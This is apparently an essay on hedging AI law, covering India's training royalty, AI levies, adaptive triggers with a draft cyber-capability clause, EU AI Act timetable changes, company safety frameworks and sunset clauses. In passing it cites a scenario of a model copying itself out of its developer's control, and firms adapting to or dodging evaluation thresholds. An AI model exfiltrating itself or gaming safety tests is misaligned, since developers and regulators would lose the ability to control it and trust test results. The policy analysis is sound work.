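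Nasscom, the trade association for India's technology industry, dissented. It regarded compulsory payment as a burden on innovation and wanted an exception for text and data mining that would let developers train on lawfully accessed works without paying, but let owners opt out. Nasscom's alternative is the better rule if training does authors no harm, and it would be cheaper to run. But it has the weaknesses of any opt-out, and authors who never learned how to reserve their rights would receive nothing even if training harmed them.

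The proposal has since stalled. Committee members told the Hindustan Times that a second paper should have followed the first within two months (*Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months*, 2026). As of October 2026, it had not appeared.

Indian courts have begun to consider whether training a language model infringes copyright, the question that the scheme would avoid. In the first Indian decision on it, Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court issued an interim order in the news agency ANI's case against OpenAI. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, call the order a "narrow escape" for OpenAI. The Hindustan Times opinion piece *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026) warns developers against misreading an interim order as permission to use news without a licence. If Parliament enacted the scheme, developers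 would owe royalties whoever won the case.

### Levies on AI providers

Congress has settled a copyright dispute before without having to decide whether the copying infringed. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 put a royalty on digital audio recorders and blank digital media, and barred infringement suits against consumers who used them for non-commercial copying. But the Act defined a type of machine, and in 1999 an appeals court held that a portable MP3 player fell outside the definition, so the royalty didn't apply to the technology that replaced tape. A levy on revenue from AI services should last longer than one on models of a particular design.

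Many European countries charge a levy on phones or storage devices to compensate authors for private copying, which is lawful. Some European proposals would extend this idea to AI. In 2023 the legal scholar Martin Senftleben suggested that providers of generative AI pay a levy on what their systems produce. The money would go to collecting societies to support human authors.

Open Future, a European think tank, has proposed a charge on revenue from deployed AI. In *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025), it notes that India's scheme has much in common with its own, since both allow training on lawfully accessible works and collect money when a model is in use. It mainly criticizes India's scheme for paying only rightholders, because it thinks AI affects a much wider information ecosystem, which copyright is too narrow to repair.

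If training is lawful, it is hard to explain why India's royalty should go only to copyright owners, when a volunteer who writes encyclopedia articles may have contributed as much. Open Future's charge doesn't need that explanation, because a government can justify it like any other tax for a public purpose. If training infringes, India's scheme would be fairer to the people whose rights a developer infringed, because Open Future's charge would make them share the money with others who had no claim.

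A levy collected at deployment is also harder to avoid than rules about training. Getty struggled in London because it couldn't show where Stability AI had trained its model. A developer can choose to train in a country with permissive laws, but moving its training wouldn't let it avoid a levy on sales to Indian or European customers. But governments would have to agree on which sales each could charge for, because if twenty countries each took 2% of a company's worldwide revenue, it would owe 40%.

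### Objections to paying either way

A compulsory payment charges developers for a use that may be lawful. CCIA's *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from a trade association for technology companies, argues that copyright exists to promote progress and not to shield rightholders from competition. On this view, a royalty taxes learning from books to protect incumbents. One reply is that developers who pay are protected from lawsuits whose outcome they can't predict. This is a better reply than pointing to private copying levies, which show that legislatures sometimes require payment for lawful uses but not that they should. Whether the protection is worth 2% of revenue depends on how worried developers are about lawsuits, and a small company that is unlikely to be sued gets less out of it than OpenAI. A legislature could exempt companies below a certain revenue.

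Authors object that the scheme takes away their right to refuse. They lose that right only if training infringes, because otherwise they never had it. But money may not compensate a writer who objects in principle to helping build a machine that imitates her. Under India's scheme, she could keep her work out of training only by restricting access to it, which would also keep out readers. Allowing individual refusals would help her, but if the owners of the most valuable catalogues all refused, the licence would no longer cover everything and developers would have to bargain again. A narrower exception for unpublished or personal work might weaken the scheme very little.

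A stronger objection is that the statute would discourage voluntary licensing. In a brief opposing OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance (2026) points to deals between Amazon and *The New York Times*, OpenAI and Axel Springer, and Stability AI and Universal Music, among others. Few developers would pay a publisher more than the statutory rate for rights the statute already gave them. Some deals would survive, because developers may also want fresh news, private archives or the right to display articles. But these deals tend to involve owners with large catalogues, and a self-published novelist has little chance of getting one. If lawmakers think voluntary markets will eventually include such novelists, they have a good reason to wait.

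In the United States, these deals also affect whether training infringes copyright. The Copyright Alliance argues that training without a licence harms an existing licensing market, which counts against fair use. CCIA replies that this misunderstands the test. A statutory royalty could also affect this argument, because a judge might treat it as proof that training has a market price or as a reason to think that authors are no longer harmed. An American statute should therefore bar both sides from using the payment as evidence in cases about earlier training.

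Treaties may also limit what a legislature can do. The Berne Convention, which protects foreign authors in nearly every country, allows exceptions to the right of reproduction only "in certain special cases", and only if they do not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. Critics can argue that a licence covering every work and every commercial developer is too broad to be a special case, and that it conflicts with normal exploitation wherever publishers already sell training licences.

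According to the report of the 1967 conference that drafted this test, fair payment could keep large-scale photocopying in industry from unreasonably prejudicing authors. Supporters can cite this to argue that a paid licence meets the last condition. But payment can't cure a conflict with normal exploitation, and every new licensing deal makes such a conflict easier to show. A country that wants this kind of scheme therefore has a stronger case if it acts before the licensing market has grown.

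India's registration requirement may also conflict with the Berne Convention, which bars countries from requiring formalities before foreign authors can exercise their rights. The government could reply that authors would keep their copyright without registering, and would need to register only to collect royalties. But if the royalty is all that remains of the right to control training, an unregistered author has lost that right in practice. CRCAT could instead use developers' records to work out whom to pay, though those records would need far more detail than the European or Californian summaries require.

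## Rules that change when the evidence changes

A royalty set as a compromise between two possible court rulings will be too high or too low once the courts have ruled. The legislature could amend the rate then, or it could write an adaptive rule, a statute that provides for the change from the start.

An adaptive rule has five parts. In a royalty statute they might look like this:

- *An initial duty.* Developers pay 3% of their revenue from AI models.
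- *An indicator to watch.* The collecting body follows court cases about training that took place before the statute.
- *A trigger.* The country's highest court gives a final ruling.
- *A prepared response.* The rate falls to zero if the court finds training lawful, and rises to 6% if the court finds that it infringes copyright.
- *Someone with the power to act.* The collecting body must publish the new rate within 30 days.

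If a rule has no trigger, officials can go on studying the evidence indefinitely, and if it has no prepared response, the legislature has to start arguing about what to do just when it needs to act. The drafter of this statute hasn't prepared a response in case the court finds some training lawful and some not.

### Flood planning

Water planners have developed a way to design such rules. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) treats a plan as a sequence of actions. Planners first find the conditions under which each action would stop meeting its objective, then use forecasts to estimate when those conditions might arrive. They map the possible sequences, choose what to do first, and decide which signals will trigger the move to the next action. The Dutch government's flood programme adopted this approach, and planners for the Thames estuary used similar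 ideas.

A hypothetical coastal town has a sea wall that will protect it until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres. Raising the wall would take 5 years and protect the town up to 100 centimetres. Building a storm barrier would take 15 years and protect it up to 200. If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, the town has to start raising the wall when the rise reaches 45 centimetres and start building the barrier when it reaches 85. For now, the town only needs to measure the sea level and keep the land for the barrier free of houses.

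A trigger of 85 centimetres would fail if the sea began to rise twice as fast, because the higher wall would then have seven and a half years left and the barrier takes 15 to build. It would be safer to start the barrier when the wall has less than 20 years left at the current rate, which means at 80 centimetres if the sea is rising slowly and at 60 if it is rising quickly. The town should also watch the average sea level instead of flood damage. Severe floods are rare, so decades could pass without damage while the wall was becoming too low.

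### An AI clause on the same pattern

A legislature could use this pattern for the danger that AI models will break into computer networks:

1. Before releasing a frontier model, and every three months afterwards, the developer must pay an independent evaluator to test it on networks that the Agency has built for this purpose. The evaluator sends the results to the Agency.
2. A model meets the trigger if it takes control of a defended test network, without human help, in at least three of ten attempts.
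3. Within seven days of that result, the developer must restrict the model to users whose identity it has checked. A different evaluator must repeat the test within 30 days.
4. If the repeat test gives the same result, the restriction continues until the developer shows that its safeguards prevent other users from carrying out such attacks. Otherwise the restriction ends.
5. The Agency must publish each result within three days. It may change the test networks after public notice, but only the legislature may change the trigger.

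If models are harmless in this respect, developers only pay for the tests, but if the models are dangerous, the restriction begins without a new debate. As with the barrier, the trigger has to leave time for the response. If developers need six months to build good safeguards, the test networks should be easier to break into than the real networks the legislature wants to protect.

### Reviews and delegated powers in the EU

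The European Union's AI Act has several of the five parts but doesn't always connect them. According to *Article 112*, a page in the European Commission's guide to the Act, the Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses. Broader reviews are due by August 2028 and August 2029, and every four years after that. The Commission must therefore look at the evidence regularly, but the article doesn't specify what finding would require a change.

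The Commission's power over the computing threshold goes further, because Article 51 requires it to amend the figure of 10<sup>25</sup> operations when necessary to keep up with better algorithms or hardware. It can do so by *delegated act*, which changes details of a law without the full legislative process. It can also decide on its own to classify a model as a systemic risk, including after an alert from a panel of scientists. This lets the EU cover a dangerous model that took little computing power to train, which California's fixed threshold would miss.

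The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) limits these powers in advance. A delegated act normally takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council of member governments objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months. Either can also revoke the power at any time. The regulation therefore specifies who may change the threshold and who may stop them, but leaves open what evidence should lead to a change.

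In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) found the same gap in American and Chinese frameworks. They don't think the gap is necessarily a defect, because nobody can list every development that might matter.

### The digital omnibus

The EU changed the Act's timetable in a much less orderly way. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for uses listed in the Act, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Companies needed technical standards to show that they complied. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another in August 2025.

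In November 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the digital omnibus, offered an adaptive rule under which the rules for high-risk AI would start once the Commission had confirmed that standards or other support were ready. The law firm Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* gives the timetable. Companies would have six months after the decision for the listed uses and twelve for products. If the Commission never made a decision, the rules would start anyway, on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

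This trigger depended on whether companies could comply, not on how dangerous AI was. Businesses would have faced what CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* calls a "moving target", because the Commission could have started the countdown to compliance at any time. SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* reports that a parliamentary committee preferred fixed dates for legal certainty.

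The final law of July 2026 dropped the trigger and kept the two backstop dates. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the original rules would have begun to apply. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 January 2027 that everything was ready, the trigger would have started the rules for listed uses on 1 July, five months earlier than they will now start. Confirmation by then seems unlikely, since only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026, although the Commission could also have relied on guidelines. The legislature therefore gave up a small chance of an earlier start in return for dates that companies can plan around, which looks reasonable.

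The delay was improvised because the 2024 Act had no provision for late standards, though lateness was easy to foresee. Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that extra time doesn't fix this.

Improvising can also work well. The same law bans AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. Such systems had spread since the EU adopted the Act. A drafter in 2024 might not have thought of an indicator for them, but an ordinary amendment dealt with the problem.

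### Triggers inside AI companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have frameworks that require them to add safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of ability. In *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, published in 2026, Isaak Mengesha credits them with clear triggers, named decision-makers, and firm commitments to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. These companies have specified the change in advance more fully than the EU has. But each company chooses its own trigger, runs or commissions the tests, and can rewrite the framework.

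Mengesha's main criticism is that the triggers are internal and separated by type of hazard. If criminals used a model to disrupt the computers of a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses, the result could be a disaster even if the model was below the company's thresholds for both cyberattacks and biological weapons. Mengesha also mentions a model that copies itself out of the company's control but then fails to improve itself. He finds no explicit trigger or response for such cases.

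Other organisations would also have to respond, and they may not know what the developer plans to do. Mengesha proposes a *Scenario Response Registry*. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan. Each plan would state what would make the organisation act, what it would do, and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and point out gaps, and drills and real incidents would lead to new scenarios.

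For example, if a model were stolen, its developer might plan to ask a cloud provider to shut down the servers running it, while the cloud provider might plan to wait for a court order. The registry would reveal the conflict in time to fix it. This would be useful even to people who think a catastrophe is unlikely, since responding to ordinary cyberattacks requires the same coordination.

Companies might file vague or modest plans. To discourage this, Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans, for instance with access to public computing power or government contracts, and requiring companies to post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. But a bond could also give companies a reason to set their triggers very high, so the panel would probably have to set minimum triggers itself.

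### Improvised licensing in the United States

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

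The administration already had the power to control exports, but its use of that power to withdraw AI models looks improvised. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A developer therefore couldn't look up what test result would lead to a withdrawal, or what it would have to do to get a model back on the market.

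The government did act quickly, which matters if a model is dangerous. A delegated act in the EU could hardly have taken effect in the 19 days that Anthropic's models were unavailable. But a published trigger would have allowed the same speed and also let Anthropic argue that its models hadn't met the trigger.

### How triggers fail

Some triggers fail because nobody can measure the indicator. A legislature cares about "serious risk of loss of control", but two experts could examine the same model and disagree about whether it had reached that point. The usual remedy is to measure something close to it, such as success on a fixed test, but companies can then adapt to the test. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* warns that firms may split up or rebrand a system to avoid a regulatory threshold without making it much safer. Adapting is harder when the details of the tests are secret and change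 often, which is why the draft clause lets the Agency change the networks.

False alarms are a problem even with a good test. Suppose evaluators test 50 models a year, of which 2 are dangerous, and the test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. On average it will flag 1.8 dangerous models and 4.8 harmless ones, so nearly three-quarters of the alarms will be false. Mengesha notes that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standards. Requiring a second positive test reduces false alarms to about 0.5 a year if its errors are independent of the first's, but the two tests together will miss 19% of the dangerous models instead of 10%. The draft clause therefore imposes a short restriction after the first positive result and a longer one only after the second.

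Competition can weaken a trigger too. Mengesha reports that Anthropic has said it may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes the same threshold without them. This is defensible, since one company's caution achieves little if customers can get the same ability elsewhere, and Anthropic announced the condition openly. But if every developer adopted this condition, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them. A trigger in a statute avoids this problem by binding every competitor within the legislature's reach. Agreement on where the trigger lies may also help. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could pay to avoid a climate disaster, and cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much warming would cause it.

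A regulator that waits for complete evidence may act too late. Kolt and colleagues compare this to a pandemic, where closing a border does the most good early, when the least is known. They argue that the harm from delay can grow exponentially while the burden of a precaution grows only linearly. One of their examples is a flaw in a widely used automated trading tool. Suppose the flaw would cause $1 million of damage in the first week, with the damage doubling each week after that, and a precaution that prevents all of it costs $2 million a week. Over five weeks, the damage would be $31 million and the precaution would cost $10 million, so the precaution is worthwhile if the flaw has more than about a 32% chance of being real. Over ten weeks, the damage would be $1,023 million and the precaution would cost $20 million, so a 2% chance is enough.

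Kolt and colleagues therefore recommend acting on interim test results in such cases. Their argument is weaker for harms that grow slowly, because waiting for better evidence does less damage.

The need for speed also favours giving officials discretion, which can become unlimited. An official who may act on any evidence can catch a danger that no drafter foresaw, but could also punish a company that had criticised the government. A time limit on the official's decisions would keep most of the benefit. A statute could let the Agency restrict a model for 30 days on evidence outside the listed triggers, provided that it published its reasons and the developer could challenge them in court. To continue the restriction, the Agency would need the legislature's approval or a test result that met a trigger.

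### Questions that evidence may never settle

Adaptive rules suit the question of whether models are dangerous because evidence keeps arriving from tests and incidents. But that evidence is easier to use for tightening a rule than for relaxing one. Even if the risk of an AI catastrophe were 7% a year, ten years would pass without one about half the time. A legislature that wanted its rule to relax automatically should therefore rely on tests and near misses as well as the absence of a catastrophe.

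Consciousness is much harder to use as a trigger because there is no agreed test for it. If Ohio's declaration were to lapse when a scientific body found that some AI system was conscious, the body might never report such a finding, even if conscious systems existed. The declaration would then be permanent in practice, though the trigger would make it look provisional.

A lower trigger would help. The scientific body could report whether any system is what Birch calls a sentience candidate, meaning that there is a realistic possibility it is sentient. Experts could decide this without first agreeing on a theory of consciousness. A survey of researchers would be easier to run, but it would measure opinion, which may change with fashion as well as with evidence.

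No scientific report can settle the moral part of the question, so neither trigger would respond to it. The initial duty therefore matters more in a rule about consciousness than in one about danger, because it may be the only part that ever takes effect. A duty to keep the weights of retired models would be acceptable even if nothing else in the rule ever took effect, but Ohio's declaration would not.

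## Rules that expire unless renewed

A sunset clause needs no evidence to take effect, unlike a trigger, which works only if someone reports the evidence that sets it off. If Ohio enacted its declaration in 2027 with a ten-year sunset, the declaration would lapse in 2037 unless the legislature renewed it.

A *review clause* is weaker than a sunset clause, under which a law expires unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires someone to examine the law on a set date, but the law stays in force if nobody acts on the results. The European Commission's regular reviews of the AI Act work this way.

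Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation* that the only formal difference between temporary and permanent laws is that temporary laws end unless the legislature extends them, while permanent laws continue unless it repeals them. This difference matters a great deal because passing any law is hard. Opponents of a permanent law have to win a vote in both chambers and usually get the governor's signature to end it, while opponents of an expiring law only have to block its renewal in one chamber.

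Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next. James Madison replied that generations have no clear boundaries and that factions would fight over each renewal.

### When an expiry date should help

Gersen argues that temporary laws reduce mistakes when a legislature's first decision is likely to be wrong, because the legislature decides again later with more information. They also suit newly recognised risks, which people often overestimate after a vivid event, because a legislature can respond without committing itself for decades. Lobbyists who have to return for the renewal also have more reason to tell the truth the first time. This could be useful with AI companies, which know more about their models than legislators do.

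But if the first decision was right, a sunset clause makes the legislature pass the same law twice and gives opponents an easy chance to end it. Gersen adds that the extra information may be wasted if legislators give less thought to a law because it is temporary.

In *The Innovation State* (2015), the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás applies similar reasoning to new technology. She recommends temporary rules when regulators can't make informed predictions about an innovative product, or *sunrise clauses*, which delay a rule to give innovators time to adjust. But she limits such experiments to cases where the doubt is about which rules are best, not about risks to public health or safety. On that view, a sunset clause might suit a rule about AI-run companies but not one about models that could cause a catastrophe.

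In *Lasting legislation*, Kysar (2011) is much more sceptical and denies that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Legislators do use them for other purposes. For example, expiry dates in the 2017 US tax cuts lowered the projected cost from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, although watchdogs expected a later Congress to extend the cuts.

### What happened to laws with expiry dates

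Starting in 1976, at least half of American states passed sunset laws, which would close government agencies unless legislators renewed them after a review. The reviews took a lot of time and closed few important agencies. A 1990 survey by Richard Kearney found that twelve states had given up their sunset laws, citing cost, lobbying, little public participation and fewer closures than people had hoped for.

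A recent study by Jones and Quandt is more favourable. Using about 60 years of data, they found that real GDP per person was about 27%, or $9,000, higher within ten years of a state adopting sunset laws, according to Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*. An effect that large is hard to believe, since few agencies closed. Excluding states that lack a good comparison also shrinks the estimate considerably, and the estimate is negative for some groups of adopting states. Quandt's more modest conclusion, that sunset laws work only if agencies believe they might really expire, is easier to accept.

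Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, reports that most of the temporary laws he studied in Israel's parliament had expired, although scholars often assume that legislatures renew such laws as a matter of course. Temporary laws rose from 3.49% of all new laws in the first Knesset to 15.41% in the nineteenth. He found little sign that legislators were using them as experiments, which supports Kysar.

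Sunset clauses may also help bills to pass. Fagan and Bilgel examined 1,025 bills from the US Congress of 2007–2009 and found that 13% of those with a time limit became law, compared with 5% of the others. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, ran an experiment. They showed 1,639 American adults liberal, conservative or neutral proposals for laws on drug overdoses or public health insurance, with or without a sunset clause. The clause didn't increase support overall, but it made liberals, though not conservatives, more willing to accept the other side's laws.

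These were members of the public rather than legislators, but the result is a warning to opponents of Ohio's declaration that a sunset clause might win over enough doubters to pass a bill that would otherwise fail. If Fagan and Bilgel's rates applied and a permanent declaration would last 40 years once passed, its expected duration would be 5% of 40 years, or 2 years. A ten-year declaration would have an expected duration of 1.3 years if the legislature never renewed it, but 2.6 years if it always renewed it once. Proposing a sunset clause therefore helps opponents only if the bill is likely to pass anyway or the renewal is likely to fail.

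### The lapse of Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. Congress enacted it in 2008 with an expiry date and kept renewing it, which gave Congress chances to change it. In the 2024 renewal, for example, Congress wrote into law the FBI's internal procedures for approving searches of Americans' data.

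In April 2026 Congress extended Section 702's deadline twice, first by ten days and then until 12 June. The House approved the second extension by 261 votes to 111, according to The Washington Times (2026). The House had also passed a three-year renewal, but the Senate declined to take it up. On 11 June another extension failed in the House, and the next day Section 702 lapsed for the first time, as EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) had predicted.

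Part of the dispute was about the law itself, since privacy groups want agencies to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages. But Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames the lapse on President Trump's attempt to tie the renewal to a voting bill, and *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a separate quarrel over who should oversee the intelligence agencies. Neither issue concerns whether the surveillance works. The law was not renewed even though the government credits the programme with contributing to over 60% of the president's daily briefing (Michigan Public, 2026).

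The lapse has had little immediate effect because of a transition clause. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force continue until they expire, and that a court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives 17 March 2027 as the likely end date. By early December Congress hadn't restored the law, though some members hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill.

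*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal of a temporary law depends less on the law itself than on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would replace it. If an AI disclosure law expired, the permanent policy would often be no disclosure requirement. A committee chair who was content with that could let the law lapse even if most legislators wanted to keep it.

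### A three-year limit on state AI laws

Expiry dates have become part of the argument over who should regulate AI in the United States. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would limit preemption of state laws to three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

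During those three years, the draft would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Large developers would instead have to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law. The draft also requires twice-yearly audits of leading AI companies, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

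The time limit makes the freeze more robust. If models are dangerous and the federal rules prove too weak, the states get their powers back after three years without persuading Congress. If the federal rules work well, Congress can renew the freeze. If it fails to, companies will have to comply with several sets of state rules, which would be expensive but reversible. But three years is a long time in AI, and a state could do little about a danger that appeared in the first month.

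A drafter should let the freeze expire but leave the federal duties in place. If the duties had the same expiry date, a deadlock in Congress could end them before any state had written a replacement. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a later Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, and the same advice applies to it.

The House draft would also extend another temporary law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Attaching a renewal to a larger bill saves legislators time, but it makes the renewal depend on support for the rest of the bill.

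### Rost's proposal for exclusion laws

In his June 2026 article for The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost points out that none of the state bills and laws he counted has a sunset clause or any provision for scientific review. He suggests that Oklahoma's ban on AI personhood could have included a ten-year sunset. The ban would apply today, but legislators would have to reconsider it as the science developed.

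Rost also proposes a minimum for states that won't accept an expiry date. If a body such as the National Academies reported that scientific understanding of AI's cognitive states had materially changed, the legislature would have to review the ban. This condition is easier to meet than a finding that some AI system is conscious, so it avoids part of the problem with using consciousness as a trigger. But it is still a review clause, so legislators could hold a hearing and then leave the ban in place.

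The sunset is the better of the two proposals, though ten years is rather long. If the AI researchers in the survey Rost cites are right, a declaration of nonsentience has at least a one in four chance of being false by the time it expires. A four-year term would limit the damage and require only an occasional vote by the legislature.

A *conditional sunset*, which Underhill and Ayres also tested, would combine his two ideas. The law lapses unless an evaluation reaches a specified finding. Ohio's declaration could lapse after four years unless a scientific body found good evidence that no AI system in use was conscious. Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness, so the body might be unable to make that finding, and the declaration would end. If the declaration instead lapsed only on proof that a system was conscious, it might never end. The drafter therefore has to decide which side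 bears the burden of proof.

Rost's analogy with the Dickey Amendment supports his worry about research better than it supports his remedy. He argues that institutions responded to the signal Congress sent, and that the drop in funding for gun violence research lasted 24 years. But the signal wasn't the only cause, because the same spending law moved $2.6 million, the amount the health agency had been spending on firearm research, to other work. None of the state AI bills redirects funding this way.

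The amendment was also temporary. Congress put it in an annual spending law and renewed it each year. Funding finally recovered when Congress set aside $25 million for the research in the 2020 budget, even though the amendment was still in force. So an expiry date alone would not guarantee that research on AI consciousness continued. *After the sunset* adds that temporary laws can affect behaviour even after they expire. A legislature worried about research should fund some, or at least state in the statute that the declaration doesn't discourage it.

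### Fixed, adaptive and expiring rules

The invented losses used earlier to compare licensing with disclosure can show when an expiry date is worth having. Suppose those losses are split evenly between two equal periods, and everyone learns after the first whether models are dangerous. If models are dangerous, the loss in each period is 50 with no rule, 10 with licensing, and 20 with disclosure and emergency powers. If they are not, the losses are 0, 15 and 2.5.

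A fixed disclosure rule stays the same in both periods, so it loses 40 if models are dangerous and 5 if they are not. An adaptive rule starts with disclosure, then switches to licensing if models are dangerous and to no rule if they are not. An expiring rule starts with disclosure and lapses if models are not dangerous. If models are dangerous, the legislature renews it with probability $r$.

| Rule | Loss if dangerous | Loss if not dangerous |
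|---|---|---|
| Fixed disclosure | 40 | 5 |
| Adaptive rule that switches correctly | 30 | 2.5 |
| Expiring disclosure | $70-30r$ | 2.5 |

The adaptive rule is the best of the three in both states if it makes no mistakes. Suppose a false alarm imposes licensing with probability $f$ when models are safe. The expected loss in that state is then $2.5+15f$, which is lower than fixed disclosure's 5 only if $f$ is below 1/6. If the rule also misclassifies dangerous models as safe with probability $m$, and so removes all restrictions, its expected loss in the dangerous state is $30+40m$, which is lower than 40 only if $m$ is below 1/4. A test that is wrong 10% of the time in each direction is within both limits, with an expected loss of 4 when models are safe and 34 when they are dangerous.

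Expiring disclosure does worse. If models are dangerous, it matches fixed disclosure only when renewal is certain. With a 90% chance of renewal it loses 43, and with a 50% chance it loses 55. Its only advantage is that it loses 2.5 less than fixed disclosure if models are safe. With a 90% chance of renewal, it is the better choice only for someone who puts the probability of danger below about 45%. With a 50% chance, the threshold falls to about 14%.

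The best argument for an expiring safety rule is that the deadline might lead to a stronger one. If every renewal replaced disclosure with licensing, the loss in the dangerous state would be $70-40r$, which is lower than under fixed disclosure when $r$ is above 3/4. Some legislatures might pass such a law once everyone knew models were dangerous. But Section 702 shows that unrelated disputes can stop a renewal the government considers vital, and an AI safety law would also have powerful opponents.

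The case for an expiry date is stronger for more burdensome rules. Keeping licensing for a second period when models are safe causes a loss of 15, six times the loss from keeping disclosure. If the legislature renewed licensing 90% of the time when models were dangerous and let it lapse when they were safe, the expiring version would have a lower expected loss than the fixed one as long as the probability of danger was below about 79%. A transition clause like the one for Section 702 would reduce the risk further by letting existing licence conditions continue for a year while legislators negotiated.

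These calculations assume that the truth comes out before the renewal vote, which is unlikely with consciousness. Suppose instead that the legislature has learned nothing and is just as likely to renew Ohio's declaration whether it is true or false. In the second period, keeping the declaration costs 50 if some AI systems are conscious, because courts have to ignore their suffering. Letting it lapse costs 1 if none are, because courts may waste time on claims about machines' feelings. If $q$ is the probability that some systems are conscious, a sunset clause reduces the expected loss by

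$$(1-r)\bigl[50q-(1-q)\bigr].$$

This is positive whenever $q$ is above 1/51, or about 2%, as long as the declaration has some chance of lapsing. Beyond that, the chance of renewal affects only the size of the benefit. For disclosure, the same calculation favours an expiry date only if the probability of danger is below 1/13, and at that level having no rule was already better than disclosure.

The two results differ because the harm is 30 if the disclosure law wrongly lapses and 2.5 if it wrongly survives, whereas for the declaration, wrongly surviving is much worse. The figures are invented, but they seem right about which mistake is worse in each case. If the declaration lapsed, AI systems would still have no legal rights, and the only change would be that courts could again consider evidence. If a duty to report incidents lapsed, officials might miss a warning they needed.

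Sunset clauses therefore suit exclusion laws better than safety duties, and a bill that contains both should not have a single expiry date. If Rost's ten-year sunset applied to all of Ohio's bill, the sections that make owners liable and require them to report serious incidents would lapse along with the declaration. The legislature could put a four-year limit on the declaration and the ban on personhood, and leave the liability and reporting sections without an expiry date. If it also wants to keep machines off the electoral roll, that rule should go in a separate permanent section, since it is useful whether or not the machines feel anything.

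## What hedging costs

Putting a permanent section and an expiring one in the same bill takes extra drafting and leaves part of the law weaker than one side would like. Every hedge has some drawback like this, measured by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best available rule under the answer that turns out to be true.

In the hypothetical comparison of licensing with disclosure, disclosure costs 20 units if models are dangerous and 5 if they are not. If AI training was already lawful, a levy on it costs developers the whole payment. If AI systems feel nothing, users gave something up needlessly to protect them.

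### What evidence is worth

Nobody knows the true state in advance, so lawmakers have to work with the expected cost. If the chance of danger is 30%, disclosure has an expected loss of

$$0.3\times 40+0.7\times 5=15.5.$$

A legislature that knew whether models were dangerous would choose licensing if they were and no rule if they were not, for an expected loss of 0.3 × 20, or 6. The hedge's expected loss is 9.5 higher. That difference is the expected cost of hedging, and also the most the legislature should pay for evidence that settles the question before it chooses. Decision theorists call it the *expected value of perfect information*.

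Real evidence can be wrong, so it is worth less than perfect evidence. Suppose a test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whether or not models are dangerous. The legislature would choose licensing after a positive result and no rule after a negative one. The test would reduce its expected loss by 5, to 10.5. A test that is wrong 30% of the time would be worth nothing, because disclosure would still be the best choice after either result. The legislature should fund improvements to such a test until its result could change the decision.

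This is a reason to pay for research, and also to prefer rules that produce evidence. If two rules have the same losses, the better one is the one that also shows officials how models behave. Licensing produces some evidence, since applicants must submit test results. With no rule, officials learn only what companies choose to publish.

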